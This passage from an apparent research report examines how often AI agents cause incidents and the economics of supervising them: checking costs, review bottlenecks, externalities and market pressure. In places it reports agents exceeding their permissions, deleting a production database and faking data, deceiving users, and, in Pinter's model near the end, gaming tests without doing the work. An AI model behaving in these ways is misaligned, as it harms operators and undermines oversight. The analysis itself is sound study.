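Estimates of how common these failures are vary widely. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files, cyber intrusions and financial transactions. But in a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 65% had experienced at least one agent-related incident in the past year. If each respondent came from a different organisation, about 272 organisations had an incident in that year.

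Part of the gap comes from what each source counts as an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the OECD's definition of an AI incident requires harm, while other definitions include near misses. Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay the cleaning firm twice and the bank blocks the second payment. A survey respondent might call that an incident, but a database of harmful events would leave it out.

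Broad databases contain far fewer relevant cases under a narrower definition. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes an archive of 354 records published by FlashLabs. The archive includes research and policy news, and only 127 records involve confirmed harm. Just 25 are labeled as cases of agents running out of control, which is close to the Vienna total. Of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, 336 concern generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted, and 81 of those led to real harm.

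Some researchers look for incidents in users' posts. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 cases of what it calls scheming, such as deceiving users, in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X. People are more likely to share a conversation when something strange happens, so scheming could be far rarer in conversations overall.

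| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna database | Incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022 | 30 |
| METR | Cases in tests and real use where agents clearly acted against users' intentions | 44 |
| Manifold Security, in IT Brew | Publicly reported harmful actions that operators did not intend, July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 |
| FlashLabs, in Mynavi News | Security events, research and policy news | 354, of which 127 with confirmed harm |
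| Kumar and colleagues | Public disclosures, including vulnerabilities and demonstrations | 487, of which 184 with real harm |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in OraCore | Scheming in transcripts shared on X | 698 |
| Cloud Security Alliance, autumn 2025 | Respondents with a security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% of 445 |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Respondents with an agent-related incident in the past year | 65% of 418 |

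The surveys are loosely worded, and reports of their results can make stronger claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* described the 65% with "agent-related incidents" as having had cybersecurity incidents, a narrower term. In the autumn survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions and 8% said this never happened. The head of Zenity, the security company that paid for that survey, called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which treats everyone who did not answer "never" as having a routine problem.

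Token Security, which sells protection for agents, paid for the January survey and helped write the questionnaire. People who have had an incident may also have been more willing to answer it. But loose wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because 35% reported financial losses. If that percentage covers only respondents with incidents, about 95 organisations lost money in a single year, more than three times the Vienna database's total since 2022. Some of those losses may have been as small as the $31.43 in the Operator case.

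### Why most incidents stay private

A company that loses money because of its own agent has little reason to say so publicly. Lemkin and the operator of DataTalks.Club chose to describe their incidents, but a newspaper revealed the AWS interruption about two months after it happened. Pustozerova and colleagues find no security reporting standard for agents. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported, but the EU has postponed its main requirements for those systems until at least December 2027.

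In October 2026, American agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in which highly capable agents exceed their limits without anyone telling them to. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the guidance mainly concerns training and evaluation. It would therefore do little to help uncover a failure like the one at PocketOS.

Developers may know of many more cases. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many were not public, although some came from routine internal tests. The number is too uncertain to use as an estimate, but it suggests that a public list could miss many cases.

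Public records can also be wrong about the damage. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, but Lemkin recovered his data. The OECD labels its summary as AI-generated.

### Why none of these figures is a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate per action requires the number of failures and the number of actions. The Vienna database does not record how many actions went well. The Cloud Security Alliance's 65% is the share of organisations with at least one incident, and an organisation that uses agents more has more chances to have one.

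If every company's agents took 500,000 actions a year, and each action had the same independent chance of causing an incident, that chance would have to be about one in 476,000 for 65% of companies to have at least one incident. If the agents took only 5,000 actions a year, it would have to be about one in 4,800. The same survey result is therefore compatible with failure rates per action that differ by a factor of 100. The result also counts a company with one incident the same as a company with 50.

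Tests have a known number of runs, but their conditions differ from ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, none of which caused harm. Eurasia Review cautions against treating this as a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to see the most the agents could do.

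It is just as hard to tell from incident records whether supervision works. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 8% of the records about agents that needed approval involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. This difference is weak evidence for approval prompts because the first group consists almost entirely of weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated before anyone was hurt. It contains only two failures or attacks from actual use, while the second group has 33. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent security products, warn against using the difference to judge the effect of autonomy. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, public sources don't show whether a safeguard worked or failed, and companies seldom report cases in which one worked.

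## What supervision costs and when it pays

Nobody has a reliable failure rate for AI agents, but a company that uses them still has to decide how much checking to pay for. Most of the expense is the verification cost, meaning the skilled people's time and the delay needed to find out whether an agent's work is right. If one in 500 of the invoice agent's payments is wrong, and a clerk paid $40 an hour spends a minute checking each payment, the company spends about $333 for each wrong payment the clerk reviews. That is worth spending to prevent a $20,000 loss, but not a $200 one.

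### The break-even rule

A check pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss per error × borne share of harm > cost of the check

The borne share of harm is the fraction of the damage done by a firm's agents that the firm ends up paying for. It can be well below 100%, because some of the damage falls on customers and other outsiders.

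Suppose, for illustration, that the invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a day, 0.5% of them are wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company $200. Checking a payment takes one minute of a clerk's time, which costs about $0.67. An attentive reviewer who catches 80% of the errors saves an average of $0.80 per check (0.005 × 0.8 × $200). Checking every payment is therefore only just worthwhile, because the company spends $6,667 a day to prevent $8,000 in losses. The checks also take 167 hours a day, which requires about 21 full-time people.

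A less attentive reviewer can turn this gain into a loss. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a reviewer who caught the same share of wrong payments would save only $0.14 per check. But that reviewer would probably also work faster. At eight seconds per payment, the pace in Yan's experiment, a check costs $0.09, so the review would still save slightly more than it costs, though it would let through 43 of the 50 wrong payments each day.

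| Case | Error rate | Errors caught | Damage per error | Borne share | Saved per check | Worth $0.67? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer | 0.5% | 80% | $200 | 100% | $0.80 | Yes |
| Inattentive reviewer | 0.5% | 13.6% | $200 | 100% | $0.14 | No |
| More accurate agent | 0.1% | 80% | $200 | 100% | $0.16 | No |
| Firm pays for half the damage | 0.5% | 80% | $200 | 50% | $0.40 | No |
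| Payment to a new account | 0.1% | 80% | $20,000 | 100% | $16.00 | Yes |

Checking becomes less worthwhile as agents improve. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, even an attentive reviewer saves only $0.16 per check, about a quarter of what the check costs, so checking every payment no longer pays. But if the company then has the agent make 100,000 payments a day, the number of wrong payments rises from 50 to 100 a day and the total damage doubles.

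An automatic checker also reduces how much human review saves. If it stops 89% of the wrong payments, the error rate among the payments it lets through falls from 0.5% to about 0.06%, and an attentive person reviewing those saves about $0.09 per payment. This assumes people catch the errors the checker missed as often as they catch other errors, which is probably optimistic.

The rule leaves out the cost of delay and of false alarms, and either could reverse a close result. If the reviewer wrongly holds one correct payment in 100, and each mistake takes $15 of staff time to sort out, false alarms add about $0.15 to the cost of every check, which is more than the attentive reviewer's net saving of $0.13.

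### Why firms check selectively

Checking rare, large payments can be worthwhile even when the agent is very accurate. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily payments go to new bank accounts, and a wrong one costs the company $20,000. With an error rate of 0.1%, an attentive check saves an average of $16 per payment, or 24 times its cost. Even the inattentive reviewer would save $2.72 per payment. One clerk could check all 100 in under two hours. At the same error rate, checking the other 9,900 payments would cost about $5,000 a day more than it saved.

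Across all 10,000 payments, the average loss per error is $398, so an attentive check saves about $0.32 on average. A manager who used the average loss would conclude that no payment is worth checking and give up a saving of $1,600 a day that costs $67 to obtain.

Large mistakes may be too rare for the company to measure the error rate for new accounts precisely, but it only needs to know whether that rate is above the break-even point. When a wrong payment could lose $20,000, an attentive check pays for itself if more than about one payment in 24,000 is wrong. For a possible $200 loss, the threshold is one in 240.

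The loss also depends on how much money the company can get back. A clerk may need only an hour to recover a $20,000 double payment to an honest supplier, while $2,000 sent to a fraudster is probably gone. If the company selected payments for review by size alone, it would check the one that is easier to recover.

Some people who work with agents already reason this way. The Gusto engineer who checks actions by hand on live systems told Vorwerck that he weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a likely mistake would be.

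### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, which includes a company's private data. If computing power doubles, this cost halves.

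The cost of verifying work is an expert's wage multiplied by the time before an error shows, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good choice. The wait adds to the cost because the expert is responsible for the outcome until it is known. Experience shortens the work, but it also raises the wage. If an expert checks twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

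A task is worth automating if an agent can do it for less than a person's wage. A firm can afford to verify the work if checking it costs less than the verification budget, which is the most the firm will pay to make sure the work is right. In the first invoice example, that budget is $0.80 per payment. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
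|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching bills to purchase orders |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Choosing suppliers whose reliability will show only after years |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing the office printer |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Building a partnership with a supplier over many years |

The verifiable share is the share of all tasks that fall in the Safe Industrial Zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen because computing power can grow much faster than human experience. They argue that firms will then use agents for work that nobody properly verifies.

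The measurability gap can be misleading on its own. Suppose a company has ten tasks, of which six are cheap to automate and six are affordable to verify, but only four are both. The gap is zero because the two counts are equal, yet two tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone because they are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the risk comes from such tasks.

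In this model, more computing power can't directly reduce the verifiable share. It makes more tasks cheap to automate, and some may be easy to verify, which would raise the share. The share falls only if verification becomes more expensive or firms become less willing to pay for it. The main reason given for expecting a fall is that agents take over the routine work that turns beginners into experts, which would leave fewer people able to check the agents later. This resembles Bainbridge's warning that operators lose their knowledge of a plant when they stop running it by hand.

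"Runaway Risk" is also too strong a name for some of the work in that zone. When the invoice agent's error rate fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the value of a check fell from $0.80 to $0.16. A firm that cut its verification budget to match would move ordinary payments into the Runaway Risk Zone because its agent had improved. Leaving those payments unchecked is dangerous only if some errors could be very large or if other people bear the losses.

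### Whether human checking can keep up

The claim that human checking can't scale is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as ordinary execution, not human verification, once it becomes measurable, as when a program passes an automated test. Human verification therefore includes only work that people have not learned to measure, which still depends on people. How much of this work there is, and how quickly it shrinks, are empirical questions that can't be settled from the model.

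For the invoice agent, it may be small. Software can compare each bill with its purchase order at almost no extra cost per payment. If the software clears 9,500 of the 10,000 payments and sends the other 500 to a person, the company needs about one full-time clerk instead of 21. Someone still has to test the software, but that work doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of payments.

Checking can also be much easier than doing the work. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which people can verify without knowing how the AI found them. Tasks with a clear measure of success have a similar advantage. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro ran an agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three code changes ready in the morning. The engineer's team uses such agents to improve scores on its tests of self-driving software, so before a person looks at anything,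 the agent can discard changes that don't raise the scores.

Better displays can make the remaining human checks cheaper. If the clerk sees the bill, the purchase order and the supplier's old and new bank details side by side, a check might take 15 seconds instead of a minute. Each check would then cost $0.17, and about five people could check all 10,000 payments.

A company can also check a random sample. The precision of a sample depends mainly on its size, so 2,000 payments show the error rate among a million payments about as well as among 100,000. Checking 200 payments a day would cost $133 and would quickly expose a fault that made 5% of them wrong. But if there were 10,000 payments, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including a particular forged bill. Sampling therefore scales well for common errors but badly for rare disasters. To catch those, the company needs rules that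 select risky payments in advance.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to turn to sampling and automated tests. They are more sceptical of using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots. Their model represents this risk as a large penalty, but they assume its size rather than estimate it from data.

As agents multiply, people probably can't inspect every action, but they may not need to. The pessimistic view is most convincing for work like choosing a supplier, where people can't quickly test whether a decision was good and learn little from sampling recent decisions because the results are not yet known.

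### Thinner review at one company

Software is a good place to look for this bottleneck because companies record both the work and the reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before merging it. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced a target for engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged with the help of AI.

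By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, had risen 2.31-fold. The company's total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

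Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to human review.

| For every 100 pull requests before the target | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Some of these may have been careful, but one would expect this pattern if reviewers had too little time.

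Detailed review also slowed. Before the rise in volume, 90% of pull requests that received a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up mainly by sending fewer pull requests through detailed review.

The available measures of quality show no sudden decline. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This could mean that much of the earlier review had not been worth the time, or that the AI reviewers were good substitutes. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also opened more bug fixes, and the data can't show whether these repaired old faults or new ones.

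A company doesn't necessarily spend less on AI when it gets cheaper. At one company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company set no limit on this spending, which is one reason the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for other firms.

AI accounted for only part of the increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI use had multiplied output by 1.46. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

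### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work from lines of code to finished software. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on AI use, and compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 180%, but raised releases of finished software by only 30%.

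The 180% figure for commits includes agents that work alone, but the 30% figure for releases doesn't, because the researchers didn't measure those agents' effect there. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%, far more than releases. The decline from stage to stage is clearest for agents that work alongside a programmer.

| Stage of production | Increase after adopting agents that work alongside the programmer |
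|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

The 65% increase in pull requests is reasonably close to the 46% that He and colleagues attributed to AI, although the two studies involved different developers and methods.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with further work, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means extra AI output is of limited use without more human effort. Suppose a 1% increase in code would raise the next stage's output by 0.5%. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no extra human effort, doubling the code would raise that stage's output by 21%,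 and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The estimate depends on the model's assumption that AI output is worthless until a person reviews it, except where AI automates a stage completely. Companies don't always wait for that review. If 68% of pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study had a human review and 85% were merged, at least 17% must have been merged without one. Reviews might have shown whether those changes were worth having.

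Checking is also only part of the work between writing code and releasing it. Someone has to decide what to build, test it with users and prepare it for sale. Some of the added code may be longer than a person would have written. The researchers also found more new apps in online stores but no increase in total use, perhaps because the apps were poor or customers had not found them yet. The gap between commits and releases is therefore good evidence that people limit the gains from AI, but it doesn't measure how much of that limit comes from checking.

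Companies can respond by moving people to the stages where work piles up. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends smaller coding teams and more effort on merging, releasing and maintaining software. This would let more people check the work without waiting for new experts, provided that the people who wrote the code are also good at reviewing it.

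### What fewer interruptions are worth

Approval prompts take up more than the time needed to read them, because the agent stops until someone answers. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests).

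If auto mode caused that increase, the prompts had been expensive. Suppose a programmer costs $80 an hour, produces work worth that much and answers 20 prompts an hour. A 25% gain in output would be worth $20 an hour, or $1 for each prompt removed. Spending eight seconds reading each prompt would account for only $0.18 of that, so most of the cost would come from waiting and broken concentration.

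The 25% figure doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference, however. Anthropic sells the product and does not explain how it made the comparison or whether it used a control group. Programmers who already produced more may have been more likely to choose auto mode. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early users of AI tools were far more productive than their coworkers even before they adopted the tools. Programmers may also use auto mode for routine work that produces many small pull requests, and keep manual approval for slower work on live systems.

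A company could compare auto mode with manual approval by randomly assigning programmers to one or the other for a few months. It would need to count the faults that reached customers as well as the pull requests, and measure the time colleagues spent reviewing the extra code.

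## Competition, unpaid harm and the pace of deployment

When a company decides how much to check its agents, it weighs the cost of checking against its own losses, but the agents' mistakes can also hurt other people. Harm to outsiders that the company doesn't pay for is called an externality. For the same total damage, the larger this share is, the less checking is worthwhile for the company. Competition can make the problem worse, because customers often can't tell which companies supervise their agents well, and a company that takes time to do so may lose business to one that doesn't.

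### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the company loses its own money, so its borne share of the harm is about 100%. If the agent overlooks the cleaning firm's bill for two months, the firm may have to borrow to pay its staff. The company loses nothing unless the firm charges interest or stops working for it, so its borne share could be close to zero. Many failures fall in between. PocketOS, for example, lost its own database, but the 30-hour outage also hurt its customers.

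The share of harm a firm bears also depends on whether the victims can find out who harmed them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent whose orders affect a vendor, a rival, a manufacturer and possibly the safety of workers, none of whom agreed to let it place orders. It argues that a firm can be made to bear such harm only if someone can trace it to that firm, which requires a record linking the agent's decisions to its actions. Poor records therefore make failures harder to repair and reduce the share of harm the firm bears. A firm might save money by keeping few records if outsiders then can't prove what its agent did.

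Harm is especially hard to trace when several firms' agents contribute to it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says developers are unlikely to be held liable for many such harms under current rules, because the cause is difficult to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed or spread thinly. If late payments cost each of 500 suppliers $20, the total loss is $10,000, but no single supplier has much reason to pursue a claim.

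### How a lower share reduces checking

Catalini and colleagues argue that each deployer adds checking until the cost of a little more equals its benefit to the deployer. That benefit is the benefit to society multiplied by the share of the harm that the deployer bears.

In a simple version, each hour of checking prevents harm worth *b*, and *v* hours of checking a day cost *kv*²/2. The cost rises faster than the hours because the company does the easiest checks first. One more hour then costs about *kv*. A company that bears a share *x* of the harm gains *xb* from that hour, so it stops when *kv* = *xb*, or *v* = *xb*/*k*. The best level for society, which counts all the harm, is *v* = *b*/*k*. The table uses *b* = $120 and *k* = $10.

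| Borne share | Hours of checking a day | Harm prevented | Cost of checking | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | $1,440 | $720 | $720 |
| 50% | 6 | $720 | $180 | $540 |
| 25% | 3 | $360 | $45 | $315 |
| 0% | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A company that bears a quarter of the harm does a quarter of the checking. It still achieves 44% of the possible net benefit, because the first hours of checking cost the least. The other nine hours would prevent another $1,080 of harm for $675, but the company would save only $270.

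How much less a company checks when it bears only part of the harm depends on how the cost of checking rises. If every check costs the same, a small drop in the company's share of the harm can end checking altogether. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments, a company that bore only half the damage had no reason to check any of them. If the cost of an extra hour rises with the square of the hours, a company that bears a quarter of the harm does half as much checking as one that bears all of it. Catalini and colleagues assume only that each additional unit of checking costs more than the last, so they can conclude that firms check too little, but not by how much.

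Checking can also benefit other deployers by producing tools and shared knowledge about safety. If the company discovers that its agent misreads a common invoice format and reports this to the platform, the fix protects every other customer. Catalini and colleagues include these benefits when they compare what a deployer gains with what society gains. A company might therefore check too little even if it paid for all the damage its agents did.

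In a related version of the model, however, a firm with more agents spends more on verification because it has more to lose. It spends less if the agents are better aligned with what people want, and as little as it can if failures cost it nothing. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire expert checkers in fields such as healthcare and finance, where failures are expensive for the firm, but not where the harm is spread across many people and enforcement is weak. They present this part of their paper as a sketch and have not tested it on data.

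### Buyers who cannot judge supervision

Firms can supervise their AI agents too little even when all the harm falls on their own customers. Customers would pay to avoid that harm, but only if they could tell which sellers were careful. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 as a "market for lemons", after the American term for a bad used car.

Suppose companies can hire outside firms whose AI agents pay the companies' bills. A well-supervised service is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs $75 to provide. A poorly supervised one is worth $40 and costs $30. If half the sellers are careful and buyers can't tell which, a buyer will pay at most the average value, $70. The careful sellers would lose $5 a month at that price, so they leave or stop being careful. Buyers then expect poor supervision and pay no more than $40. Each sale now produces a gain of $10 instead of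 $25, shared between buyer and seller.

This collapse isn't inevitable. If more than about 58% of sellers were careful to begin with, buyers would pay over $75 and the careful sellers could stay in the market. Buyers can also learn from experience or run their own tests, although a one-month trial may not include a forged bill.

Sometimes the buyer is an agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent reviewing a contract finds another agent in a public directory to summarise some of the clauses. The second agent runs on a cheaper model and returns a fluent but wrong summary, which the first agent adds to its report.

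In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose between AI systems of uncertain quality. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. They learned only slightly over ten rounds.

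When participants saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they were better at avoiding poor systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Even when participants had full information and could see which systems were right 90% of the time, they delegated only about 58% of decisions to those systems and lost about 20% compared with delegating every decision.

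This supports the idea that buyers choose badly when quality is hidden, but it doesn't test whether careful sellers leave the market, because the researchers fixed the share of poor systems. It also concerns accuracy, which is easier to put into one number than supervision. Still, a platform or deployer could publish a simple figure on supervision, such as the largest payment its agents can make without approval. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to cleaner restaurants. They also warn that sellers tend to publish only favourable information, so a voluntary figure might mislead unless an outsider checks it.

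Buyers of AI agents can currently learn little about their safety, because most of the AI Agent Index's safety entries for business platforms lack public information. These gaps don't show how much more buyers would pay for good supervision. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay extra for a trustworthy record of how an agent did its work, which would reward careful sellers.

### Pressure to deploy quickly

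A company that replaces staff with agents can lower its prices, and its competitors may have to follow. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites news reports that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026 and that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with agents. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. These reports are evidence that companies use AI to cut labour costs, or at least give AI as the reason for job cuts. They don't show that prices fell or that competition forced the cuts.

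Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a different externality, but the share of the harm that a firm bears works in a similar way. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps the whole saving in wages. The worker then has less to spend, which reduces sales across the industry. With four identical firms in the market, the one that replaced the worker bears only a quarter of those lost sales.

In the paper's illustrative example, AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, and each replacement costs the industry sales worth 35% of that wage. With very many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits. By the same formula, they automate 1.5 times as much with two firms and 1.75 times as much with four. A monopolist would bear all the lost sales, so it would automate the right amount by this measure. It would still have little reason to prevent harm to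 its suppliers, so less competition would not necessarily mean better supervision.

The model is about consumer spending and does not include supervision. But if the workers a firm replaces are also the people who could have checked its agents, excessive automation would reduce supervision too. The model has not been tested on data.

Firms may also hurry to win customers before their rivals do. The *International AI Safety Report* says developers that delay a model for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, quotes a participant who traced severe harms to "corner-cutting on safety" and pressure to deploy. These sources mostly concern the companies that develop AI, and the second reports opinions rather than measurements.

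The evidence that organisations are deploying agents quickly is better than the evidence about why. According to KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026), 54% of organisations were deploying agents in early 2026, up from 12% in 2024. KPMG sells advice on managing agents and gives no sample size with these figures. Competition could explain the increase, but so could better agents, which firms would want even without rivals.

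The claim that investors push companies to deploy sooner is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Organisations in KPMG's survey planned to spend an average of $207 million on AI over the next 12 months, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Managers with budgets that large presumably want results to show their shareholders. The figure doesn't show what shareholders asked for, or whether they would accept slower deployment in return for fewer failures.

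Platforms that charge for usage earn more when agents do more work. Spending on Claude Code rose steeply at the company that He and colleagues studied, which shows how quickly that revenue can grow. An agent waiting for approval uses little computing power, so these platforms have a financial reason to reduce approval prompts. This may influence their choice of default settings, but that is an inference. Anthropic says it made auto mode the default for safety and convenience, and a platform whose agents often deleted databases would also lose customers.

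### Why many firms hold back

Failures can be expensive for the deployer too. Many respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey reported financial losses from incidents involving agents, and an outage like the one at PocketOS gives customers a reason to leave. If firms expect to bear such losses, they should be most cautious where a mistake would hurt their own business, even if no law requires it.

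Surveys show much of this caution. Lichtenberg reported in *HBR* (2025), a Fortune article, that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes alone. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or non-core processes. The figures come from a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Amazon Web Services and Workato, an automation company, sponsored the survey, and both sell products that could help firms use agents more widely.

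That survey measured trust rather than use, and agents have improved since, but later evidence still shows firms limiting what agents do. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that companies were restricting agents' actions and access, and deciding when people must step in. It cited a report from earlier that year by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research, based on 500 large organisations. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16% had deployed agents across the whole organisation, and 12% were comfortable giving them broad access to sensitive data.

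Cost or usefulness may explain some of this restraint. One chief executive told Business Standard that most companies should use cheaper, less capable models for now, and that security was not the only reason. In the Harvard survey, 22% named unready business processes as a main obstacle, and 22% named the limits of their technology. A firm that keeps its agents on simple work because its databases don't connect may expand their use as soon as the databases are connected.

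KPMG found that rapid deployment and tighter rules can go together. The share of organisations that require people to validate agents' outputs rose from 22% in early 2025 to 63% a year later. This is evidence that competition doesn't make every firm drop its safeguards to keep up. But requiring someone to validate outputs doesn't ensure that they look closely, as the testers who approved dangerous commands showed.

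These surveys also can't show whether firms are equally careful about harm to other people. A company that keeps agents away from its core processes is protecting its own income, as the borne-share argument predicts. The same company might let an agent handle complaints with little supervision, because a customer wrongly denied a $30 refund may not pursue it. A better test would compare how closely firms supervise two tasks with similar total damage, one where the firm bears most of it and one where outsiders do.

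### Market prices and shared risk

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether market prices could themselves discourage agents from misusing resources. In his model, each firm gives an agent some computing capacity, which the agent splits between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The agent's objective gives weight to both the firm's expected profit and the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The firm's owner knows this but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

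Falling wages limit the misuse. If agents everywhere do less useful work, firms need fewer employees to work alongside them. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so wages fall until firms hire them all again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents' objective includes profit, they shift some capacity back to useful work.

Shared risk weakens this effect. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hits every firm becomes, such as a failure that spreads through common systems. If the chance of that loss is *q* and firms would keep a fraction *ρ* of their income after it, they keep 1 − *q* + *ρq* of their income on average. With a 10% chance of losing half their income, they keep 95% on average. The loss reduces profit but not the agent's score on the unauthorised task, so a higher risk makes useful work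 less attractive to the agent. If the loss reduced both by the same proportion, a higher risk would not have this effect.

The two effects can lead to very different outcomes in the same economy. In one illustration, agents divert either about 3% or about 87% of capacity (a third outcome, at 35%, is unstable). At 3%, firms expect to keep about 86% of their income, so useful work remains attractive. At 87%, firms expect to keep only about 2%, so the agents have little reason to return to useful work. The illustration is extreme because it assumes the shared loss would destroy 99% of output.

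Each owner ignores its own small effect on the shared risk, so firms tend to install too much AI when there is only one industry. A small coordinated cut would then make people better off. The result can reverse with two industries, for example if one makes software and the other makes devices that need it. More AI in the device industry can make software scarcer and raise its price, which encourages the software industry's agents to do more useful work.

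Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score well without doing the job. He finds that more verification doesn't always make people better off. When one owner verifies more, its agent does more useful work and the firm's profit rises. When all owners verify more, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. This makes useful AI work less profitable, so the agents divert some capacity again. Without shared risk, owners would verify slightly too much, because each one overlooks this effect. In Pinter's numerical example, an owner's gain from a little more verification would be about 6% larger than the gain to everyone. With shared risk, verification also makes the common loss less likely, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

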